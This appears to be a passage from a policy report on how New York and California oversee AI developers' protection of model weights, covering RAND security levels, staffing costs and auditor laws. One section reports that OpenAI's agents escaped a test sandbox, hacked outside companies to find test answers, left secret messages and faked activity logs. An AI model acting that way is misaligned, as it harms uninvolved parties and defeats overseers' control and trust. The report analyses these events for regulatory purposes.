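The department also has to deal with ordinary software flaws. In August 2026 it warned banks about a vulnerability in IT software, and it later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the firms it oversees (Pape, 2026, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*). If AI keeps increasing the number of such flaws, the division will have fewer people to spare for DIGIT.

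### Can DIGIT borrow the examiners?

The superintendent can probably lend DIGIT some examiners. The RAISE Act neither mentions nor forbids sharing staff, and it makes DIGIT an office within the examiners' department, reporting to the superintendent. The fee on developers should cover the examiners' time.

The examiners could help DIGIT read frameworks, question companies and plan voluntary visits, but they could not use their powers over banks on AI developers. Part 500 covers anyone who needs a licence, registration or similar authorisation under the banking, insurance or financial services laws, according to a draft of its latest amendment (New York Department of Financial Services, 2022). AI developers register with DIGIT under the General Business Law, so registering does not bring them under Part 500. DFS could not easily change this by rewriting the definition, because its authority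 for the regulation comes from those same three laws (New York Department of Financial Services, *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, 2023).

DFS's financial regulation connects to AI developers in two indirect ways. Some technology groups own payment companies with New York licences. DFS can examine those companies, but the licences would not entitle it to inspect their parents' training clusters. Part 500 also requires banks to check their suppliers' security, so a bank that sends customer data to an AI developer may ask detailed questions about the developer's defences. The bank will mainly be concerned about its own data, which may be on different systems from the developer's newest weights.

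DIGIT may have one stronger tool in the superintendent's subpoena power. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 306*, the superintendent, or anyone the superintendent authorises to hold a hearing or conduct an investigation, can subpoena witnesses and documents, and refusing without just cause is a misdemeanour. According to the New York State Senate's *Powers of the superintendent*, the superintendent also has any powers granted by "any other law of this state", which would include the RAISE Act.

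A developer would reply that the superintendent's general power to investigate concerns consumers of financial products. DIGIT would have its strongest case in a hearing over false information on a registration form, because the RAISE Act expressly provides for such hearings. If DIGIT had asked on the form how many people can read the weights, and a court had upheld the question, DIGIT could subpoena the access records. No court has decided whether DIGIT may ask that question or issue that subpoena.

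### Was DFS the right choice?

Before the March 2026 amendment, developers would have answered to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, neither of which routinely examines companies. DFS does, and it has shown that a state agency can develop technical skill after taking on a new job. It adopted Part 500 in 2017, created a division to supervise it two years later, and by 2021 was settling cases that began with its own examinations. Over the past five years it collected $575 million in penalties of all kinds, according to *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026), so it is used to confronting companies with strong legal teams. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it may seek a similar leading role in AI. DFS could also give each of five or ten AI developers much more attention than it gives each of its 3,000 financial firms.

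The first argument against DFS is that its power to examine banks does not extend to AI developers. Its staff learned to judge banks by visiting them repeatedly and comparing what they found, but DIGIT's staff can do this with developers only if invited. DFS also shares the supervision of many banks with federal examiners, and no federal agency examines AI developers in the same way. Finally, the department has mainly been concerned with customers' data and money. The homeland security division deals more often with terrorism and with the federal agencies that track foreign spies, so it would more easily learn that a particular intelligence service was targeting a company.

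DFS was probably the better choice, because explaining a spying threat to examiners takes less time than training examiners at an agency that has none. The homeland security division could also pass on warnings to DFS. But the advantage is small as long as DIGIT has to rely on documents. Legislators who assume that DFS supervises AI developers the way it supervises banks will overestimate how much New York knows about the protection of model weights.

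## What would it take to judge a defence against state attackers?

A DFS examiner can tell whether a company has blocked the easy ways to steal its weights. Judging whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service requires a security scale that covers attackers that capable, and people who know what such a service can do. Such a scale exists, but by the estimate below, applying it to five developers would take at least a dozen people, and probably several times that.

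### Five levels of security

The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop. For each level, it lists the minimum measures such a system would need.

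| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, a log of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops, and a test by outside experts |
| SL3 | Organised crime groups and dishonest employees | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff, except on an isolated network |
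| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and no phones near the weights |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, with supervision for everyone who enters |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything on the lists for SL1 to SL3.

Two of the five levels concern state attackers, and they differ in how highly the attacker prioritises the target. SL4 covers operations that a leading country can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the few operations to which it gives its best people and tools. An operation to steal the weights of the world's most capable model could plausibly be one of those few.

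RAND's lists give an assessor something to compare a company's claims with, which neither state's law does. At SL3, a level meant to stop criminals, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights. The developer whose framework says that only 40 employees can copy the weights of its newest model would therefore fall short of SL3 even if its claim is true. Some of RAND's experts thought the number of people with any access should be in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

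The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. A few believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warned that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An agency's finding that a company was at SL4 would therefore be an opinion that qualified people could reasonably dispute, and a company facing a fine could call some of them to testify.

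### Work on the scale since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to change that with engineers from the leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In March, the group published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft models the attacker as about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and skills well ahead of anything publicly known.

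The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Programs that need the weights would run in "weight enclaves", sealed parts of an isolated network where only approved code can run. Each enclave would sit in one building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Staff would fall into five grades of trust, and even those in the top grade would work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues left open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. They also noted that the protections built into today's commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks on the chip.

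The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which implies that none has done so. Their current level is harder to determine. *Securing AI Model Weights* noted that companies' voluntary policies often name the kind of attacker a model should be protected against, but that is a goal and doesn't show how well the model is protected now. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker had to estimate developers' present level because it is "not publicly stated anywhere". The state laws don't require companies to report it.

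Two other projects suggest that the 2024 scale may already understate the problem. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by the RAND report's lead author for a national effort to reach the top level, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. A criminal group might then manage attacks that only a state could carry out when RAND matched its measures to attackers, and a company that met SL3 in 2024 could be less safe today with the same defences. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the research ideas behind a model and counts 44 ways to steal them. Some of those ideas can leak in a short conversation. An assessor who looked only at weights, the only secret that the two laws mention, could pass a company that was losing the knowledge needed to train a comparable model.

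### What an assessor has to examine

RAND counted 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups, and warned that strength against one group does not make up for weakness against another. An assessor therefore can't examine the two or three most important subjects and assume the rest are similar. These are roughly the main subjects and the people qualified to judge them.

| Subject | What to check | Who could judge it |
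|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Every person and automated account that can read or copy them, and who can grant that access | An engineer who has run the access systems of a large computing cluster |
| Hardware | Whether the chips keep the weights encrypted outside their own protected memory, and whether anyone has tampered with the servers | A specialist in chips and their built-in software |
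| Suppliers | Whose software, parts and staff touch the systems, and whether those companies are as secure as the developer | An investigator of supply chains, with a software engineer |
| Staff vetting | Background checks, repeated screening, and what happens when a colleague reports a worry | Someone with counter-intelligence experience |
| Network exits | Every connection out of the protected area and the limit on how much data it can carry | A network engineer |
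| Detection | Whether the logs are complete, whether an intruder could edit them, and whether anyone reads them | An investigator who has dealt with state attackers |

Some of these checks are harder than they look. RAND's SL3 list calls for extensive screening every six months of everyone with access to sensitive systems. An assessor can count the completed forms in an afternoon. But RAND also cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that led to a conviction for stealing an employer's data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. It is more useful to find out whether an engineer at the company would report a friend and whether anyone would act on the report, but that takes an experienced interviewer.

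The assessor also has to ask the same questions about each environment where a company may hold weights. RAND lists five: where the company trains the model, where researchers experiment with it, where staff use it, where it serves customers, and the premises of a client that runs its own copy.

An assessor who has dealt only with criminals would probably leave out some attack methods. RAND estimates that eight of the 38 methods are beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states. This is the practical reason RAND requires outside testers at SL4 to have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. Very few people have that experience, and most of them got it working for a national government.

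State inspectors would also have difficulty getting into the building. At SL4, a company should never let third parties, including state inspectors, near the weights or the protected area that holds them. The draft SL5 standard would require an escort in the most sensitive rooms for anyone outside the highest grade of trust, which requires vetting that state employees have not had. A company could make an exception for inspectors, but each exception would give spies another way in. Without one, inspectors would have to rely on records that company staff collected for them.

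### What each method would miss

A company might claim that the data leaving the data centre where it keeps its best model amounts to no more than 5% of the size of the weights per year. RAND gives this limit as an example for SL4. At that rate, a thief would apparently need 20 years to copy the weights.

A document reviewer who knew the subject would ask how the company had measured the size of the weights. If they take up two terabytes, a limit of 5% a year allows 100 gigabytes to leave. But a thief may be content with a rougher or partial copy, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size, which here is 200 gigabytes. Half of that could leave in a year without breaching the limit, so a limit of 10 gigabytes would be safer. A good reviewer could work this out from the documents, but could not tell from them whether the limit applied to a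 maintenance connection that a contractor had installed.

An inspector could find that connection by comparing the network plan with the cables and the equipment's settings, but would miss a fault in the equipment itself, whether accidental or planted by a supplier that a foreign service had infiltrated. Equipment that has been tampered with will generally report that it is working normally.

Testers would check whether the limit works in practice instead of relying on the equipment's reports. At SL4, RAND wants a team to start at the server that holds the weights and look for any way of getting data out. But testers have to obey the law and the company's conditions. They cannot threaten an engineer's family, place a recruit in the company and wait three years, or corrupt a chip at the factory, as a state could. They also know only the techniques they have encountered, and several of RAND's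 national security experts said that most of the serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

Because attackers may use unknown techniques, RAND requires layers of defence that would each hold even if all the others had failed. SL3 needs two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers check each layer separately while the company switches off or hands over the rest, and if one layer fails, the whole system fails. This is the best available substitute for knowing what a foreign intelligence service can do, but it means a company claiming SL4 needs four tests instead of one.

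### Comparable assessors

The British government's AI Security Institute is one of the largest public bodies that test frontier AI. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. In October the British government added another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

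The institute's recruiting is encouraging for the states. The New York Times reported that its staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. DIGIT could afford that pay, since average pay at DFS is already about $158,000. It would find it harder to offer work as attractive, because the British staff test the newest models and see their results cited around the world, while a state inspector would spend much of the year reading access logs that could never be published.

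Even this institute does not judge defences against state attackers. Its published work covers what models can do, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how easily users can get past their safeguards. It has no regulatory power and does not learn how companies train their leading models. Even an agency with a hundred experts on AI behaviour would also need people who understand chips, building security and espionage.

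The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It was due to receive about $10 million this year, slightly less than New York budgeted for DIGIT. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration has planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research.

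The US government's checks on how well defence contractors protect sensitive files are a closer parallel to an inspection. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification has three levels. When the Defense Department proposed the current rules in 2023, it estimated that a Level 2 certification would cost a larger contractor about $118,000 over three years, including the company's own preparation. At that rate, checking five AI developers would cost about $590,000 over three years, slightly less than Cal OES receives each year for SB 53.

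But a Level 2 assessor checks a fixed list of 110 requirements from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. In RAND's scheme, meeting that whole standard is one of several dozen items at SL3, a level not meant to stop states. The department uses its own assessors for Level 3, which is designed with more persistent attackers in mind.

### How many people the states would need

Cal OES's two positions come first because California's developers have been filing for almost a year. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee did not say how the two employees would divide their time, so the following figures are assumptions.

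A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year after holidays, leave and training, so two work about 3,600. If half of that goes on running the two channels, reviewing incident reports and messages from the public, and writing the annual report, 1,800 hours remain. Five large developers each publish a framework, and reading one properly, with its updates, might take 40 hours, or 200 for all five. That leaves 1,600 hours for the 20 quarterly summaries the same companies send each year, or 80 hours per summary, which is two weeks of one person's time. If the other duties took 80% of the year instead of half, each summary would get 26 hours.

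Either figure gives Cal OES enough time to read a summary carefully and write back with questions. But it cannot judge weight security on paper, because the summaries can leave out theft altogether.

An inspection might take a team of eight: one specialist for each of the six subjects in the table above, one for building security, and a leader. They would spend three weeks preparing, four weeks at the company's offices and data centres, and three weeks writing up the findings and checking that the company has fixed the worst problems. That is 80 weeks of work, or 3,200 hours, for each developer. Inspecting five developers a year would take 16,000 hours, the work of nine full-time specialists. A manager, a lawyer and someone to run the secure systems that hold the findings would bring the total to 12 positions.

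The testing estimate is based on six people working for 12 weeks at each company, or 2,880 hours. The last row of the table below shows the estimate if a company claims SL4 and each of its four layers needs a test of that length. The estimates use a cost of $650,000 a year for each specialist, about twice the average for a DFS employee, and $309,000 for each other person, the amount California budgeted for each of its two positions.

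| Work for five developers in one year | Hours | Positions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 20 summaries and five frameworks | 1,800 | 1 | $309,000 |
| Inspecting each developer once | 16,000 | 12, including 3 support staff | $6.8 million |
| Testing each developer once | 14,400 | 8 | $5.2 million |
| Testing four layers separately at each developer | 57,600 | 32 | $20.8 million |

Inspections alone would cost 11 times what Cal OES receives for SB 53 and about two-thirds of DIGIT's budget. Adding a single round of tests would bring the cost to $12 million, more than DIGIT's budget. Using the four-layer tests instead would raise the total to 44 positions and $27.6 million.

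These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. They would double if ten companies qualified as large developers. Inspecting each company every two years would halve the second row. A team of four spending six weeks on each developer would need only 4,800 hours a year, but that is still the work of nearly three full-time specialists, and four people could not cover every subject. The estimate of $650,000 may be too high, given what the British institute pays. No plausible change to the assumptions would let two people who already have another job do the work.

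New York could pass the cost on to developers through its fee, so the money is a smaller obstacle than it seems from the total. Finding nine suitable specialists would be harder, especially because both states would be looking for the same people at the same time. One team working for both states would avoid inspecting each company twice.

### Checking claims instead of defences

A sceptic could say that this sum is irrelevant. Neither law requires strong security, only a framework that the company follows and describes truthfully. On this view, a few capable people in a state office are enough, because they only need to notice when a claim is empty or false, not know whether a company could defeat a foreign intelligence service.

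The sceptic is right about empty claims. One person with RAND's lists could read all five frameworks in the 200 hours already allowed for them, which is a ninth of a full-time position. The reader would look for what kind of attacker the company means to stop, how many people can copy the weights, how many independent layers protect them, and who last tested those layers. A framework that includes none of this is empty, and the reader could recognise that without knowing about chips. The reader could also catch contradictions, such as a company claiming to resist state attackers while letting 40 people copy its weights.

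Detecting false claims takes a little more work. Each year the office could choose one statement from each company's framework, without announcing which beforehand, and ask for the evidence. Two people might spend three weeks on each company, requesting the live access list and the past year's logs and interviewing the administrators. Five such checks would take 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of a position. Companies would have to be careful about every statement because any of them could be checked. This would probably do more to keep companies honest than a full inspection announced in advance, at a small fraction of the cost.

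The plan is legally weak because Cal OES cannot insist on seeing an access list, and DIGIT could do so only after writing a rule and probably defending it in court. In practice, the plan would also give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague, unless the office had the power to reject vague ones.

Spot checks can verify facts, such as the number of people on a list. A claim that a company's defences would stop most operations by a foreign intelligence service is a prediction that skilled attackers would usually fail. Two generalists with three weeks and a set of logs could not disprove it, because the defence could fail even if every record were in order. Only the testers in the last row of the table could seriously test that claim.

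## What did the first year of California's law show?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and eleven months later Cal OES has not published how many reports it has received. The act did not cover the year's best-known AI incidents, and the state learned about them from public announcements. No state official is known to have come closer to examining a developer's security than the attorney general, who issued a subpoena and did not need SB 53 to do so.

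### No public count of reports

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the portal. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director whose division includes Cal-CSIC, replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say how many reports had come in.

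Developers may well have filed no incident reports, because the act covers so few events. But large developers must send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk even when nothing has gone wrong. Five companies filing every three months would have sent 15 summaries by the end of September. Snow told legislators that the summaries would help Cal-CSIC spot patterns that attackers might exploit, but did not say whether any had arrived. The annual report due on 1 January 2027 only has to cover incidents, so the public may never learn whether every company filed its summaries. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

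Seven months after the act took effect, Snow said that Cal-CSIC had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents but was still establishing procedures for handling a serious report.

### Agents that broke into other companies

The main incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetches software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the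 answers to the test.

The models took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. They also broke into the assets of a customer of another company, Modal Labs (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

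Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack with its own test, and it said so on 21 July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told legislators that an outside evaluator had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

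The main reason SB 53 did not require a report was that no deaths or injuries were known and the damage was far below $1 billion. The act's remaining category, a model that deceives its developer, was a closer call. Pho reported for Mission Local that OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reported that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether models would falsify logs.

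OpenAI would still have had a good reply, because the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow gave legislators no reasoning on this point. To settle the question, Cal OES would have needed the right to see the agents' logs and someone who could interpret them.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the act fairly, but these incidents were not routine. Snow had called them the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved parties.

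In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though unfinished. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Wiener also joined Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, and an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies to agree on a safety pact with each other (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

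OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. At the hearing, OpenAI's John Lindsay said the company supported requiring frontier developers to secure their model weights, which neither California nor New York requires. No committee member asked OpenAI or Anthropic how they protect their weights.

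### What the companies left out

Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. They were more detailed than the act's "short and plain statement". In August OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. OpenAI also found that its training might have rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when their normal tools failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

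OpenAI also let two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited what they could study. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine three questions that matter for judging how well a developer protects its weights: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed and how well it had carried out its own investigation.

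In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not made the incident public.

A company whose weights are stolen has even less reason to disclose the incident. Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems and could announce the attack without OpenAI's consent. When spies copy a developer's weights, there is usually no other victim who could disclose the theft.

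The agents were looking for test answers, not weights. OpenAI had meant the sandbox to have a single, controlled connection to the outside, but its own models found a way through. A spy trying to send a copy of the weights out of a company's network would look for the same kind of flaw. Lindsay said that OpenAI had completely redesigned its testing environment, but Cal OES has no right to check this.

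### A complaint that OpenAI broke its framework

In February the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own published framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group argued that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

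OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence, so it relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous.

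The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office had few people to spare, and the Legislature's funding for eight SB 53 positions did not start until July. A week after the complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability programme while his office investigated sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

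The Midas Project found an apparent mismatch by comparing two public documents, OpenAI's framework and the safety report released alongside the model. It could not have checked weight security this way, because the report on each new model need not mention weights, so there may be nothing to compare with the commitment in the framework. And if a developer can defend itself by citing ambiguous wording about safeguards that outsiders can partly see, it can do so more easily for access lists, which they cannot see at all.

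### A subpoena and a lawsuit

Bonta acted more forcefully after the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena demanded more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Bonta's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

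In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). In the suit, he also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls the company a "public nuisance", according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

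Bonta could have made a public nuisance claim, an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community, without SB 53. The subpoena didn't depend on SB 53 either, since Alabama has no similar law and its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the same attack. By early December, no developer was publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 itself.

Subpoenas could help a lot with weight security because they can be used to obtain access records, network plans and hired testers' reports, none of which a company has to publish. But Bonta served this one about ten weeks after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. If the developer that found traces of spies on 1 March kept quiet, Bonta would not know there was anything to subpoena.

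### What four companies wrote about their weights

The leading developers were publishing safety policies before SB 53 required frameworks. The table compares what four of them said about weights in 2025, before the act took effect. The companies have had reason to revise these policies since. Anthropic published a separate compliance document for California in December 2025, and OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the summer's incidents, The Next Web reported.

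| Company and 2025 policy | What it said about protecting weights | Could an official check it from the page alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | For its more dangerous models, it aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" | Only the aim. The policy listed the attackers it covered and left out state programmes that specifically target the company. |
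| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | For models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, it recommended security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" | Only the aim. An official could look up RAND's list, but not see which measures were in place. |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | It listed types of control, such as restricted access, and called for checks by "third-party auditors" | No. An official would need the auditors' report. |
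| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | For its most dangerous models, it promised protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | No. Almost any level of security could fit the phrase. |

An official with no engineering training could still have seen from these policies that neither company was promising to keep determined spies out. Google DeepMind recommended RAND's SL2 for those models, well below what stopping a foreign intelligence service would require, although it recommended more for models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic was open about the state attackers it did not expect to stop.

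None of the four policies gave the number of people who could copy the weights, which an inspector could have checked in a day. Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to "a small number of experts", which might mean five people or 200.

The companies can also change their promises. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that these same four had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. An official checking whether weight security was getting worse would have to keep old versions of the promises and compare them with the new ones.

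### Employees as a second source

Employees can tell the state what a company's framework leaves out. SB 53 protects certain employees who go to the attorney general and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

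The narrowing matters for weights because the people who see a security shortcut are often not responsible for safety. Suppose engineers on a training team share one powerful account to save time, and anyone using it can copy the newest model. A security engineer whose job is to prevent thefts would probably be protected when reporting this, but a researcher on the training team or a contractor who maintains the servers probably would not.

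There are no figures on how often employees have used the channel. The attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of their reports each year from 1 January 2027. Employees who spoke openly in 2026 mostly expressed general worries about the technology. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one reason for leaving was the difficulty of defending against models that exploit the systems they run on. Such statements may prompt officials to ask questions, but they contain little that officials could check.

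### Which failures more staff would fix

Cal OES had neither the legal power nor the people to learn much in 2026, and the two problems need different remedies.

| What went wrong in 2026 | Cause | Would more staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack | The act's definition of an incident | No |
| A theft of weights that hurt nobody would also have gone unreported | The same definition | No |
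| Cal OES could not demand logs or unredacted frameworks | The act gives it no power to investigate | No |
| Cal-CSIC was still establishing procedures in August | Funding that began six months after the act | Yes |
| A private group made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex | Probably too few people at the Department of Justice reading frameworks | Probably |
| Companies could describe their weight security vaguely | No power to reject a framework, and few people to question one | Partly |

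If Cal OES had started the year with the 12 people it might need to inspect five developers, it could have briefed the companies in January and written to them about vague passages in their frameworks. But OpenAI would still have had no duty to tell the agency about the irregular activity it noticed in May, and the agency could not have required access to OpenAI's network. It would probably have learned of the attack when the news became public in July.

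A better law without more staff would have helped more, though not enough. If the law had required OpenAI to report in May, the report would have gone to an agency with no dedicated money for SB 53. Lindsay told legislators that the outside investigators were going through billions of agent actions, which two employees could not have analysed. But those employees could have asked OpenAI whether it had stopped the tests, and could have passed the report to federal agencies, about two months before the agents reached Hugging Face.

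## Can outside assessors or other agencies supply the missing skills?

Cal OES and DIGIT can draw on experts they do not employ. California passed two laws in 2026 that should make it easier to trust private assessors of AI, and a November report for Governor Newsom recommended making their checks compulsory. Other states and the federal government could also help. But neither new law entitles Cal OES to see what an assessor finds about a company's weight security.

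### Assessors approved by the state

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the Department of Technology, to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An IVO can be a company, a university, a non-profit or one person. It must have shown expertise in assessing the risks that an AI model poses, according to the copy of the act on the bill tracker GovBuddy, *SB 813* (2026).

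No developer has to hire an outside assessor. The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes his act as a "voluntary flexible framework".

Suppose the developer that claims in its framework that only 40 employees can copy its newest weights does hire an IVO. The IVO may charge "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. The IVO's staff find the 25 automated accounts that can also read the weights, and the administrators who could grant themselves access. SB 813 does not require anyone to report these findings to the state. The IVO's annual report to GovOps and the Legislature covers its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but not what it found at a particular company.

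If an outside auditor finds a problem, the developer could fix it, or ignore it and hire a different auditor next year. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing non-profit METR, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, reprinted from CalMatters).

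Cost is unlikely to put developers off. At the rates assumed earlier for state inspectors, a thorough inspection would cost about $1.4 million per developer, or less than 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The written list of weaknesses that an inspection produces is more likely to deter them, because the attorney general could subpoena it.

An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume, if a certified model injured someone, that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Private certifiers would also have needed a plan for the risk of model "exfiltration", which means copying a model out of its developer's systems. A later version would have created a state commission with technical expertise and the power to charge assessors fees. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators dropped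 all of these provisions. Under the final act, a company's audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it.

### A register of auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, requires GovOps to run a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so checking the limit of 40 people would probably count as a covered audit. If a company hired hackers for its own reasons to try to steal the weights, that test probably would not count. The people best placed to judge a defence against spies could therefore work without registering.

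To register, auditors pay a fee and give GovOps certain information. The act's standards for auditors cover independence, objectivity and integrity, according to CalMatters' legislative record, *AB 1405* (2026). GovOps may investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

Legislators weakened the auditor independence rules before passing the act. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final act only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could join a developer as soon as the audit ends.

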